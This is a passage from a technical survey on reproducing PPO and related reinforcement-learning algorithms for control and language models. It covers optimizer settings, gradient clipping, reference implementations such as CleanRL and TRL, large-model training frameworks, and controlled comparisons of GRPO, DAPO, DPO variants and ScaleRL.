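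Huang, Liu and von Werra ran into this problem when they rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 TensorFlow program in PyTorch. To isolate the optimizer, they recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from the original program. They compared its first two epochs of training with those of their own version, which they ran with both PyTorch's Adam and an Adam they had written in the TensorFlow style.

| Measure | Original program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam |
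|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far, measured by KL divergence, and triggered clipping 4.4 times as often. The last column is good evidence that epsilon's placement was the cause, because changing only the optimizer brought the numbers back in line with the original.

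The two versions of Adam performed about equally well in longer runs with the smallest GPT-2 model. With GPT-2 XL, the largest, PyTorch's Adam caused much bigger spikes in the score and the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 with one seed. The larger model may have smaller gradients per weight, which would make epsilon more important, but Huang, Liu and von Werra did not report whether it does. An explicit warm-up would probably have reduced the spikes.

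The placement of ε had no obvious effect in control. The catalog's PPO reimplementation uses PyTorch with ε = 10⁻⁵, and its learning curves closely matched those of Baselines, which uses TensorFlow. The N+ recipe also uses PyTorch libraries with ε = 10⁻⁵. The value presumably came from the old code, without the warm-up that accompanied it there.

### Gradient clipping

Baselines caps the gradient's overall norm at 0.5. A gradient with entries 0.6, 0.8 and 2.4 has a norm of √(0.36 + 0.64 + 5.76) = 2.6, so the program multiplies every entry by 0.5/2.6, or about 0.19. This gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.46 and leaves the gradient's direction unchanged.

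With plain gradient descent, clipping would make the step about five times smaller. Adam undoes much of this reduction. If clipping shrinks every gradient by the same factor, m and √v shrink by that factor too, so the factor cancels from the step except for the influence of ε. Clipping makes a real difference only when the gradient's size changes suddenly.

Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time and then jumps to 1 for a single step. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the steps in multiples of the learning rate are:

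| | At the spike | Fifty steps later |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Spike clipped to 0.02 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Without clipping, a gradient 100 times larger than usual makes Adam's step only 3.3 times larger. But √v stays high long after the spike, so the weight then changes at a third of its normal speed. Clipping prevents both the larger step and the slowdown.

When Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for PPO-NoClip, they chose gradient-clipping thresholds of 0.1 on Walker2d, 0.5 on Humanoid and 4 on Hopper. This 40-fold range suggests that the exact value is not critical, although other settings also differed between the robots. It is also consistent with Andrychowicz and colleagues' tests, in which gradient clipping gave only a small gain.

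In language models, sudden large gradients can come from responses stuck in a loop. When MiniMax raised its limit on response length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, wrong answers grew longer much faster than correct ones. Large negative gradients accumulated near the ends of responses, where the text became garbled. MiniMax lowered the gradient-clipping threshold and the upper limit on the probability ratio. It also changed how the loss averages over tokens and stopped any response once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99. Training stabilized, but because MiniMax combined these changes, the contribution of tighter gradient clipping is unknown.

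### Adam against simpler optimizers

*Where Did My Optimum Go?* (Henderson, Romoff and Pineau, 2018) tested ten optimizers, including Adam, on simulated robots with PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, using ten seeds per setting. Adam and similar methods, which adjust the step for each weight separately, worked well only in a narrow range of learning rates and diverged as the rate approached 0.01. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which follows a running average of the gradient, gave acceptable results with PPO over a wider range. The best results came from Adam or RMSProp, a version of Adam without momentum, with a small, well-tuned learning rate.

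They also varied the momentum setting in SGD, where 0.9 is standard. Values closer to 1 made nearly all policies diverge. With PPO, lower values reduced the return only slightly on some robots, where every momentum value gave a return within 20 percent of the best. One possible reason is that changes to the policy alter the data, so old gradients soon point the wrong way.

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared four optimizers on language models. SGD normally trains such models poorly, but here it kept up with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam. The table shows average scores on six mathematics and science tests after training with GRPO, with test responses limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

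| Model and limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

Most of these differences are too small to rank the optimizers. Two of the six tests are AIME exams, and one more correct answer on either raises the average by 0.6 points. The programming results favor SGD more clearly. On four tests with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, its first-attempt success rate was 8.7 percentage points higher than AdamW's. SGD also needs no running averages, which saved 15.7 GB of memory on that model.

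Mukherjee and colleagues offer as an explanation two measurements of the cosine between the momentum and the next gradient. In ordinary supervised training it was 0.997, so the two pointed in almost the same direction. In reinforcement learning it was −0.007, which agrees with MiniMax's observation that successive gradients are weakly correlated. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the near-zero cosine to the changing policy, but very noisy gradients would produce the same result even if the policy did not change.

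They also found that √v varied 22 times less between weights in reinforcement learning, with a standard deviation of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, and concluded that separate step sizes are less useful there. This evidence is weaker because Adam's step sizes depend on the ratios of √v between weights. If every gradient were 22 times smaller, the standard deviation would fall by the same factor, but the ratios would stay the same.

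Gradients this small make the choice of ε important. If a typical √v is around 10⁻⁷, the ε of 10⁻⁵ inherited from Baselines makes up about 99 percent of Adam's denominator. Every weight then has nearly the same effective learning rate, (learning rate)/ε, and Adam behaves almost exactly like SGD with momentum.

An epsilon that is too large turns Adam into SGD with an unintended learning rate, and that rate may have been too low for MiniMax's gradients. This may explain why MiniMax had trouble with Adam while SGD worked for Mukherjee and colleagues, who gave it a much larger learning rate than AdamW. They got similar results with PPO and in longer runs, but their largest models had 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues compared six algorithmic choices in their 400,000-hour study, which included the loss, the normalization of advantages and numerical precision, but no optimizer settings.

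## Single-file and reference implementations

The orthogonal initialization that Baselines uses for PPO is in *a2c/utils.py*, a file for a different algorithm. The catalog of 37 details on the ICLR Blog Track links each detail to its code, and the links for the 13 core details lead to seven files. Someone who read only the *ppo2* folder would miss the starting weights, the network sizes and the number of parallel environments.

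The CleanRL library, which shares some authors with the catalog, puts each variant of an algorithm in one self-contained file. *CleanRL* (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, 2021) reports that users of other libraries have to understand 7 to 15 files on average, which can add up to thousands of lines of code.

### One file for each variant

The programs that accompany the catalog use the same format:

| File | Made from | Lines changed (about) | Total lines |
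|---|---|---|---|
| ppo.py, for simple control tasks | – | – | 322 |
| ppo_shared.py, with one network for policy and critic | ppo.py | 10 | 317 |
| ppo_atari.py | ppo.py | 40 | 339 |
| ppo_continuous_action.py, for robots | ppo.py | 25 | 331 |
| ppo_atari_lstm.py | ppo_atari.py | 60 | 385 |
| ppo_multidiscrete.py | ppo_atari.py | 36 | 335 |
| ppo_multidiscrete_mask.py, with action masking | ppo_multidiscrete.py | 30 | 363 |
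| ppo_atari_envpool.py, with a faster game simulator | ppo_atari.py | 60 | 365 |

A file-comparison tool can highlight the lines that differ between any two of these. If one version scores higher under the same conditions, the cause must be among those lines. In a modular library, the cause could also be a setting in a shared file that appears in neither version.

Short files are also quicker to change. Huang and colleagues needed about 40 lines to add action masking to CleanRL, compared with more than 600 in a modular library, where they also had to generalize shared classes. Most variables in a CleanRL file are global, so a researcher can interrupt a run and inspect them directly.

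The format has spread beyond PPO. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) took inspiration from CORL, a collection of single-file programs for learning from a fixed dataset.

### Stable-Baselines3 and Spinning Up

Stable-Baselines3 is built for people who want to use PPO without reading its code. They choose an algorithm and an environment, and a common interface handles the training. However, the documentation lists advantage normalization and value clipping as changes in its PPO implementation that OpenAI did not document.

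Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching code, leaves out some of the details in Baselines, such as observation normalization, so a student can read all of it and still not know how Baselines gets its scores. Unlike Baselines, it stops updating the policy on a batch once the estimated KL divergence passes a threshold. It keeps training the critic after that point, while the optional early stopping in the catalog's code halts both policy and critic updates.

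All three projects publish scores, but they check different things. CleanRL compares its scores directly with those of Baselines. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, CleanRL's *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)* page lists 492.4 ± 13.1 for CleanRL and 497.5 ± 4.0 for Baselines. CleanRL also publishes records of its runs, including the source code, settings and exact command. Stable-Baselines3's check uses only one seed. Spinning Up's covers only robot tasks, so it would not reveal an error in Atari code.

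### Duplicated code and copied quirks

The eight files in the table total 2,757 lines. The first file and all the later changes come to only about 580 lines, so nearly four fifths of the code is repetition. If someone finds a mistake in the advantage calculation, they have to fix it in all eight files, and any file they miss will silently keep the old behavior.

Copying a reference implementation also means copying its mistakes. The catalog deliberately reproduces Baselines' faulty handling of time limits, and *How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis that compares three libraries line by line, found the same fault in CleanRL's PPO. Stable-Baselines3 corrects it. Fixing the fault improves the algorithm in principle, but developers who do so can no longer expect the same scores as the reference.

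CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 also implement value clipping differently. CleanRL takes the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors, as Baselines does, while Stable-Baselines3 uses only the clipped error when a user turns clipping on. Suppose the critic's old prediction is 10, the target is 20 and ε is 0.2, and updates for other states push the prediction down to 9.5. CleanRL's loss pushes it back up, but Stable-Baselines3's loss has no gradient there, so training on this state cannot correct the error until the next batch.

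Engstrom and colleagues, whose ablations motivated CleanRL, had called for researchers to design deep reinforcement learning methods in a modular way, meaning that researchers should know what each component of an algorithm contributes. That requires components that researchers can switch on and off, which a single file can provide. The catalog's *ppo.py*, for example, has a command-line option for early stopping that is off by default. The catalog criticizes a different kind of modularity, in which one algorithm is spread over many files, but it still recommends modular libraries to people who want tested code with a simple interface.

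### Did reference code reduce disagreement?

The best evidence comes from comparing PPO and DQN in the same library. Stable-Baselines3's PPO is closely modeled on the final version of Baselines, and Hundal and colleagues found no overall difference between the two implementations over 56 Atari games. In a pilot study, they compared five implementations of DQN on three games, with five agents each. They used Google's Dopamine library as the reference because the original DQN code was hard to install and its authors had vouched for Dopamine's version. Most of the other implementations scored lower or varied widely between runs.

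Stable-Baselines3's DQN differed from Dopamine's in at least two ways. At the start of a game, before the agent had seen four frames, Stable-Baselines3 filled in the missing frames with copies of a frame, while Dopamine used zeros. Stable-Baselines3 also began reducing the share of random actions immediately, while Dopamine started later. Hundal and colleagues think the second difference could explain why the two learning curves rose at different rates.

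This suggests that a library agrees with a reference because its developers deliberately match it, not simply because they program carefully. The comparison is not a controlled test, since PPO and DQN differ in other ways and it covers only three games. Even the PPO programs that follow Baselines gave clearly different results on several games.

Janssens compared Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL on eight simulated robot and balancing tasks, using five seeds and three million steps per run. The libraries could match the scores in the original papers, but they sometimes differed significantly from one another with the same settings. The ranking of PPO and two other algorithms stayed mostly the same across libraries, but not when each library used its own defaults, which is how many people would run a baseline.

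Even giving two programs the same settings takes care. In CleanRL, the user sets the number of minibatches, while in Stable-Baselines3 the user sets their size. With 2,048 steps of data, a value of 32 means 32 minibatches of 64 steps in CleanRL and 64 minibatches of 32 steps in Stable-Baselines3. TorchRL's PPO also seems to lack gradient clipping. In two of Janssens's experiments with it, one run in five failed because the policy produced invalid actions, and the lack of clipping may have contributed.

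### From the N+ scripts to TRL

For language models, the N+ reproduction comes closest to CleanRL's approach. Huang and colleagues wrote a script for each stage of training and released the code, the trained models and the records of all four seeds, including the failures. To check against the original work, they compared their models with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat it.

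These scripts are less self-contained than *ppo.py*. They load the model with Hugging Face's Transformers library and use the DeepSpeed library to divide the training data and memory among eight GPUs. A reader can follow the PPO update in one place but has to rely on the libraries for the rest.

TRL's PPO trainer follows the N+ catalog. The library is more than six years old, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, and it used to contain a different PPO program. For a time it offered both, under the names PPO and PPOv2. The developers then deleted the old program and gave its name to the new one, according to the release notes *Major and breaking changes*. "TRL's PPO" can therefore refer to either program, just as "OpenAI's PPO" can refer to *ppo1* or *ppo2*, so a paper needs to give the version number.

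The current trainer may not last either, because it is experimental and the developers may change or remove it in any release. Hugging Face's *TRL* overview lists GRPO and RLOO, two methods without a critic, without the experimental label.

TRL also collects settings for reproducing published papers, with comments that give the source of each one. For GSPO, which clips one ratio per response, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* cites a section of the paper for the clipping range. For the KL penalty, which should be zero, it cites a comment on a proposed change to verl's code, so a researcher who had only the paper might have used a different value.

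### Three frameworks for large models

*ppo.py* runs on one computer. PPO for a large language model may need dozens of GPUs for the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model, and most of the time is spent generating responses. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that generation took 80 percent of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model. Their framework, which has the same name, therefore uses one engine, vLLM, to generate text quickly and another, DeepSpeed, to compute the gradients.

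verl makes the order of operations easy to read. In *HybridFlow* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the main PPO program is eight lines long. It generates responses, collects the critic's values, the reference model's probabilities and the rewards, computes advantages, and updates both networks. To switch to ReMax, an algorithm without a critic, a user adds one call that generates text and deletes the lines for the critic. The paper argues that older frameworks mixed such steps with code for moving data between GPUs, which made mistakes more likely.

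But those eight lines contain almost none of the details in the catalogs. GAE and the KL penalty are in the function that computes advantages, and value clipping would be in the one that updates the critic. Other code divides each model among the GPUs.

ROLL divides the work similarly. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) describes separate groups of workers for the policy, the critic, the rewards and the environment. A reward worker may check an answer with a fixed rule, run the model's code in a sandbox, or have another language model judge the response.

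Size and speed vary widely between frameworks. The table combines line counts and timings from a later paper by OpenRLHF's developers, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRLHF*:

| Framework | Lines of core code | Training time relative to OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 2,378 | 3.6 |
| OpenRLHF | 8,523 | 1 |
| TRL | 19,071 | 3.1 |
| verl | 32,325 | 1.15 to 1.39 |

The framework's own developers ran the three comparisons, which used different tasks. The paper reports average speedups of 1.22 to 1.68 over verl, but the speedups calculated from its published times are lower, as the table shows. OpenRLHF is compact partly because it relies on vLLM and DeepSpeed for much of the work, and their code is not counted.

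The frameworks have also become more alike. In April 2025, OpenRLHF reorganized its code around a single controlling program, the approach verl uses. For newcomers, *Overview of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains the basic algorithms with TRL's code, research variants with OpenRLHF, and the training of a 671-billion-parameter model with verl.

### Behavior that no single file contains

Dividing a batch among GPUs can change the algorithm itself. Suppose one GPU holds two actions with advantages of 1 and 3, and another holds two with −3 and −1:

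| Advantage | Normalized on each GPU | Normalized over both GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.34 |
| −3 | −1 | −1.34 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.45 |

If each GPU normalizes its own advantages, training discourages the first action even though it was better than expected, and encourages the last even though it was worse. OpenRLHF's developers list normalization over all GPUs among their PPO tricks, for which they cite Engstrom and colleagues. The formula is the same for both versions, so it doesn't show which one a program uses.

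The mismatch between the generation and training engines also arises outside the PPO code. After each update, the program copies the new weights to the generation engine, but the two engines may still add numbers in different orders and so round differently. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Dividing a model among a different number of GPUs can also change the order of addition.

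Checking that every ratio starts at 1 does not reliably catch a mismatch between the generation and training engines. If the program takes the old probabilities from the generation engine, the check can fail even though the PPO code is correct. If the program recomputes them in the training engine, the check passes, but the responses still come from a slightly different policy.

Asynchronous training makes runs even harder to reproduce. The generation engine keeps producing responses while the training engine updates the weights, so the GPUs spend less time waiting, but some responses come from an older policy. "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" found too little evidence for this approach in games and recommended a faster simulator instead. The simulator it used, Envpool, made training on Pong three times faster without using stale data. With a language model,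 the slow part is usually the policy, so a faster environment would help much less.

A response's staleness then depends on its length and the speed of the machines. ROLL's scheduler can also start or cancel individual responses during generation, depending on their progress and which GPUs are free. If a program trained on whichever 256 responses finished first, the batch would contain too many short ones, and the same seed could produce a different batch on a different cluster.

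Asynchronous generation rules out one of the catalog's most useful debugging methods, which is to give two PPO implementations the same seeds and compare their observations and actions until they diverge. This method once revealed a bug in the catalog's own code. With asynchronous generation, two runs of a single correct program can also diverge, so a divergence may not indicate a bug.

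## Controlled comparisons of algorithms for language models

By 2025, dozens of algorithms for training language models were competing, each with reported gains on different models, data and code. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, took the control ablations by Engstrom, Andrychowicz and their colleagues as a model and tested popular techniques one at a time in a single program. (This team, mostly at Alibaba, is not the one behind Dr. GRPO, whose lead author is also named Liu.)

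The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each size had a base version, which had only been pretrained, and an aligned version, which its developers had trained further. The experiments also used three new sets of 5,000 mathematics problems, labeled easy, medium and hard. Every run started from PPO's clipped objective without a critic, and each batch contained eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The models were evaluated on six mathematics tests. The aligned models were already so well trained that the baseline algorithm raised their accuracy by only about 2 percent.

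### DAPO and the raised clip bound

Several of the techniques come from DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025. DAPO keeps GRPO's group advantages but changes the code around them:

- It raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8.
- It drops prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, and samples new prompts until the batch is full. This is dynamic sampling.
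- It gives all tokens in a group of responses equal weight.
- It penalizes responses that come close to the length limit.
- It has no KL penalty.

The higher limit matters mainly for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio above 1.11, so neither limit affects its increase. A token with a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.012 under the old limit and at 0.0128 under the new one. A useful token that rose exactly to the limit in every batch would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. Policies tend to become less random during training and then stop finding new solutions, and the higher limit should slow this down.

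Liu and colleagues found that a higher clipping limit noticeably changed the randomness of the output only on the aligned models, where accuracy also improved. On the base models, it barely changed the randomness and sometimes lowered accuracy. The clip acted on only about 0.3 percent of the base models' tokens, so widening its range affected few of them.

The best limit also depended on model size. The aligned 4-billion-parameter model kept improving as the limit rose to 1.32, the highest value Liu and colleagues tried, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 1.28. They describe the smaller model's trend as a possible "scaling law", but limits between 1.20 and 1.32 on one model are weak evidence for that.

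With a limit of 1.2, the clip often affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can start a new line of reasoning. With a limit of 1.28, it acted less often and mostly on words such as "is" and "the". This fits the idea that the tighter limit discourages new lines of reasoning, but it does not show that those words caused the gain in accuracy.

### Different techniques for base and aligned models

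| Technique | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Upper clip limit of 1.28 | Little effect, or worse | Better |
| Equal weight for all tokens | Better, especially on hard problems | Mostly worse than averaging within each response |
| Leaving out responses cut off at the length limit | Helped at 8,000 tokens, much less at 20,000 | Same pattern |

A response cut off at the token limit counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many cut-off responses were still making progress, so leaving them out removed misleading feedback. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, more of them were stuck in repetition.

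The effect of advantage normalization depended on the difficulty of the data. On easy problems, nearly all responses soon became correct, the standard deviation of the rewards shrank, and dividing by it inflated the updates. Training was more stable without the division. On hard problems, the division made little difference. The objection behind Dr. GRPO therefore seems to matter most when a model already solves nearly all its training problems. On base models of both sizes, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's.

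### Lite PPO

Liu and colleagues combined the two techniques that had worked best on base models, batch-level division and equal token weights, and called the result Lite PPO. It has no critic and uses PPO's ordinary clip. It beat GRPO and DAPO on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base models. On the smaller model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving.

The published settings list a single random seed, 42. The shaded bands around the learning curves show how much one curve moves within an 11-step window, not the spread between runs. A collapse is a large effect, but with only one run per algorithm, it could be due to a bad seed. The evidence for the finer rankings of normalization methods and clip limits is even weaker, given how much AIME scores vary between evaluations of the same trained model.

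The setup of the comparison also favors Lite PPO. Liu and colleagues chose its two components based on results with the same models and tests. They also compared it with DAPO on base models, where they had already found that DAPO's raised clip limit did not help. The result suggests that much of DAPO is unnecessary for a Qwen3 base model. It doesn't show that Lite PPO would outperform DAPO on an aligned model, where equal token weights mostly hurt performance.

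### Twenty versions of DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. It needs neither a reward model nor newly generated responses. Researchers have published many variants of its loss. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares the original DPO loss with 19 variants in one framework, using five seeds for each. All 100 runs used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

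Li lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026 to correct for the 19 comparisons. The table shows the original and the variants at the extremes.

| Version | Accuracy (percent) | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | 0.019 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | below 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The test is too weak to support Li's conclusion that changing the loss is worth about 1 percentage point. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which is typical of the 20 versions, a variant would have to score about 6 points higher than DPO for the difference to be significant. ORPO and DPOP scored about 4 points higher than DPO, so it is unclear whether those gains are real.

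ORPO's result may simply come from imitation, since its loss includes ordinary imitation of the preferred response. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which only imitates correct solutions, scored 54.4 percent on the same model.

SimPO's poor score could come from its settings. Its loss falls as β times the gap between two responses' average log-probabilities per token rises above a margin γ. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the gap must reach 5 to meet the margin, which means the preferred response's tokens must be, on average, about 150 times as likely as the other's. Hardly any pair will achieve this. Li did not tune the variants separately, so the study compares particular settings as well as losses.

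A bug also makes the results across seeds harder to interpret. The framework did not pass the seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so many runs with different seeds were identical. Li found the bug and retrained five methods, and their ranking did not change. For the 20 versions of DPO, the appendix reports that 12 ended with the same loss on all five seeds, yet every version has a spread in accuracy of at least 0.6 points. The paper does not explain this discrepancy.

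### Rankings across model sizes

Li also compared methods on models of different sizes. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K. Strict scoring requires the answer in the expected format, and flexible scoring accepts other formats. IPO and KTO also learn from a fixed set of responses.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
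| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With strict scoring, SimPO rises from last place at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, while SFT falls from first to last. Most of SimPO's rise comes from format, since with flexible scoring it ranks fourth of five at 7 billion and SFT is still last.

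Format also explains the strange scores at 3 billion parameters. The starting model scores 62.9 percent with flexible scoring and 10.7 percent with strict scoring. SFT raised the strict score to about 18 percent but lowered the flexible score to 44.3 percent, so whether training appears to help or hurt depends on which score is reported.

The 7-billion-parameter runs predate the bug fix, so each method has in effect one run. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, Li trained only the methods that use fixed data. The reversal is a good reason not to trust a ranking from one small model, but it doesn't show whether the ranking of PPO and GRPO also depends on model size.

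The differences between methods nearly disappeared on other tests. Models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K with five methods including a version of GRPO, had scores that spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.54 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. With 5,000 test problems, a single MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order on MATH does not reliably show which method is better.

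### Ceilings and speed

A longer run can reverse a ranking as well. Khatri and colleagues, in the 400,000-GPU-hour study, tried to predict this by fitting a curve to each run's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the computing time, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the time at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Two algorithms can have the same ceiling but approach it at very different speeds.

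Their fits for two batch sizes show why the distinction matters. With 768 responses per batch, A is 0.610, C_mid is 2,542 GPU-hours and B is 1.92. With 2,048 responses, the values are 0.645, 10,909 and 1.70. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30, the curves give:

| GPU-hours | 768 responses | 2,048 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

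The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours, so a researcher who stopped at 20,000 would choose the smaller batch, while one who continued to 100,000 would choose the larger.

Three runs of the final recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat smaller differences as noise. Increasing the limit on response length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but slowed early progress. Replacing their 8-billion-parameter model with the larger Llama-4 Scout raised the ceiling to 0.710.

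Among the code changes, numerical precision had the largest measured effect. In the first round of experiments, computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain of more than four times the margin of error. The last layer contributes much of the mismatch between the generation and training engines. Its precision setting appears nowhere in the formula for GRPO or DAPO, so it is a code-level optimization in Engstrom and colleagues' sense.

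The choice of loss also affected the ceiling in these experiments. CISPO, which caps the ratio but keeps every token's gradient, and GSPO, which uses one ratio per response, both finished well above DAPO's loss. With DAPO's loss, the ceiling rose and then fell as the upper clip limit increased. CISPO gave about the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8, so it needs less tuning. GSPO was similarly insensitive to its clip limits once they were the right order of magnitude, but several of its runs diverged.

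Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time. This time, no single reversal moved the ceiling by more than the margin of error. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly slowed training, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. Going back to lower precision made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt Llama-4 Scout.

So the same precision setting added 0.09 in one program and almost nothing in another. Khatri and colleagues explain that 32-bit precision mostly helps losses like DAPO's, which are sensitive to small errors in the ratio. Similarly, on Walker2d, PPO's optimizations improved results more than twice as much with PPO's update as with TRPO's. In both cases, a single figure for a component's contribution is misleading without a description of the rest of the program.

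The early ceilings are also less certain than the later ones. The starting program became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the fits leave out the first 1,500, so the estimate for that program is based on about 2,000 GPU-hours of training. The margin of 0.02, by contrast, comes from long, stable runs. Some of the apparent gain from higher precision may come from fixing instability that a different change would also have fixed.

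*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises a more general problem with estimating the ceiling from short runs. It fitted both this curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and both matched the training data very closely. A straight line has no ceiling, so if it fits a short run as well as the curve does, the ceiling can't be estimated from that run. The plateau usually appears late, beyond most researchers' compute budgets. Predictions were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in programming and planning.

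One strong result supports the method for stable recipes. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then extended training to 100,000, and the later scores closely followed the prediction.

Li's study also tested an algorithm called CISPO, which failed, reaching only 0.15 percent accuracy on the smallest model and 5.23 percent at 1.5 billion parameters. Li set its clip range to 0.8–1.2, which clipped 73 to 85 percent of the ratios. Khatri and colleagues set no lower limit and an upper limit of at least 4. The two studies disagree mostly because they used the same name for different algorithms, much as papers on "TRPO" once did.

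### PPO, GRPO and DAPO on the same task

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each algorithm on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, and then tested it on other tasks:

| Test | Starting model | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
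| BBH (varied reasoning) | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

PPO's and GRPO's scores are too close to show which is better. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs, and Lian reports no repeated runs. DAPO's lead of 2.5 points over GRPO is more promising, but DAPO changes the clip, the token weights and the KL penalty at once. The KL penalty alone could matter, because in separate GRPO runs a weight of 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, was clearly worse than 0.0075 or 0.01.

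Dynamic sampling added more than 25 percent to the time per step and did not improve accuracy. Lian suggests that it removes correct responses and leaves the model to learn from inferior ones, but DAPO removes only groups in which every response has the same reward, and those have zero advantage anyway. Replacing them may simply not have been worth the extra time on this task. Khatri and colleagues dropped such groups without generating replacements and found a higher ceiling than when they kept the groups in the average.

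Neither GRPO nor PPO was consistently better in comparisons on other tasks. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to call software tools in response to requests in several languages. With the same rewards and training budget, models trained with GRPO made the right call 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.4 percent for PPO. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. Ideas from the GRPO version scored higher for novelty (4.14 against 3.56) and effectiveness (4.46 against 4.24), while those from the PPO version scored higher for feasibility (4.09 against 3.82).

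The tool-calling study attributes its 8.5-point gap to a difference in normalization. Its PPO program normalized advantages over the whole batch, while its GRPO program normalized them within each group. If this explanation is right, the gap comes from a line of code that could be changed in either algorithm, and the comparison mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of its implementation, as the original comparison between PPO and TRPO did. These comparisons also call for caution because each used only one training setup, and Wei and colleagues found that the winner depends on batch size.

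### Where an algorithmic change held up

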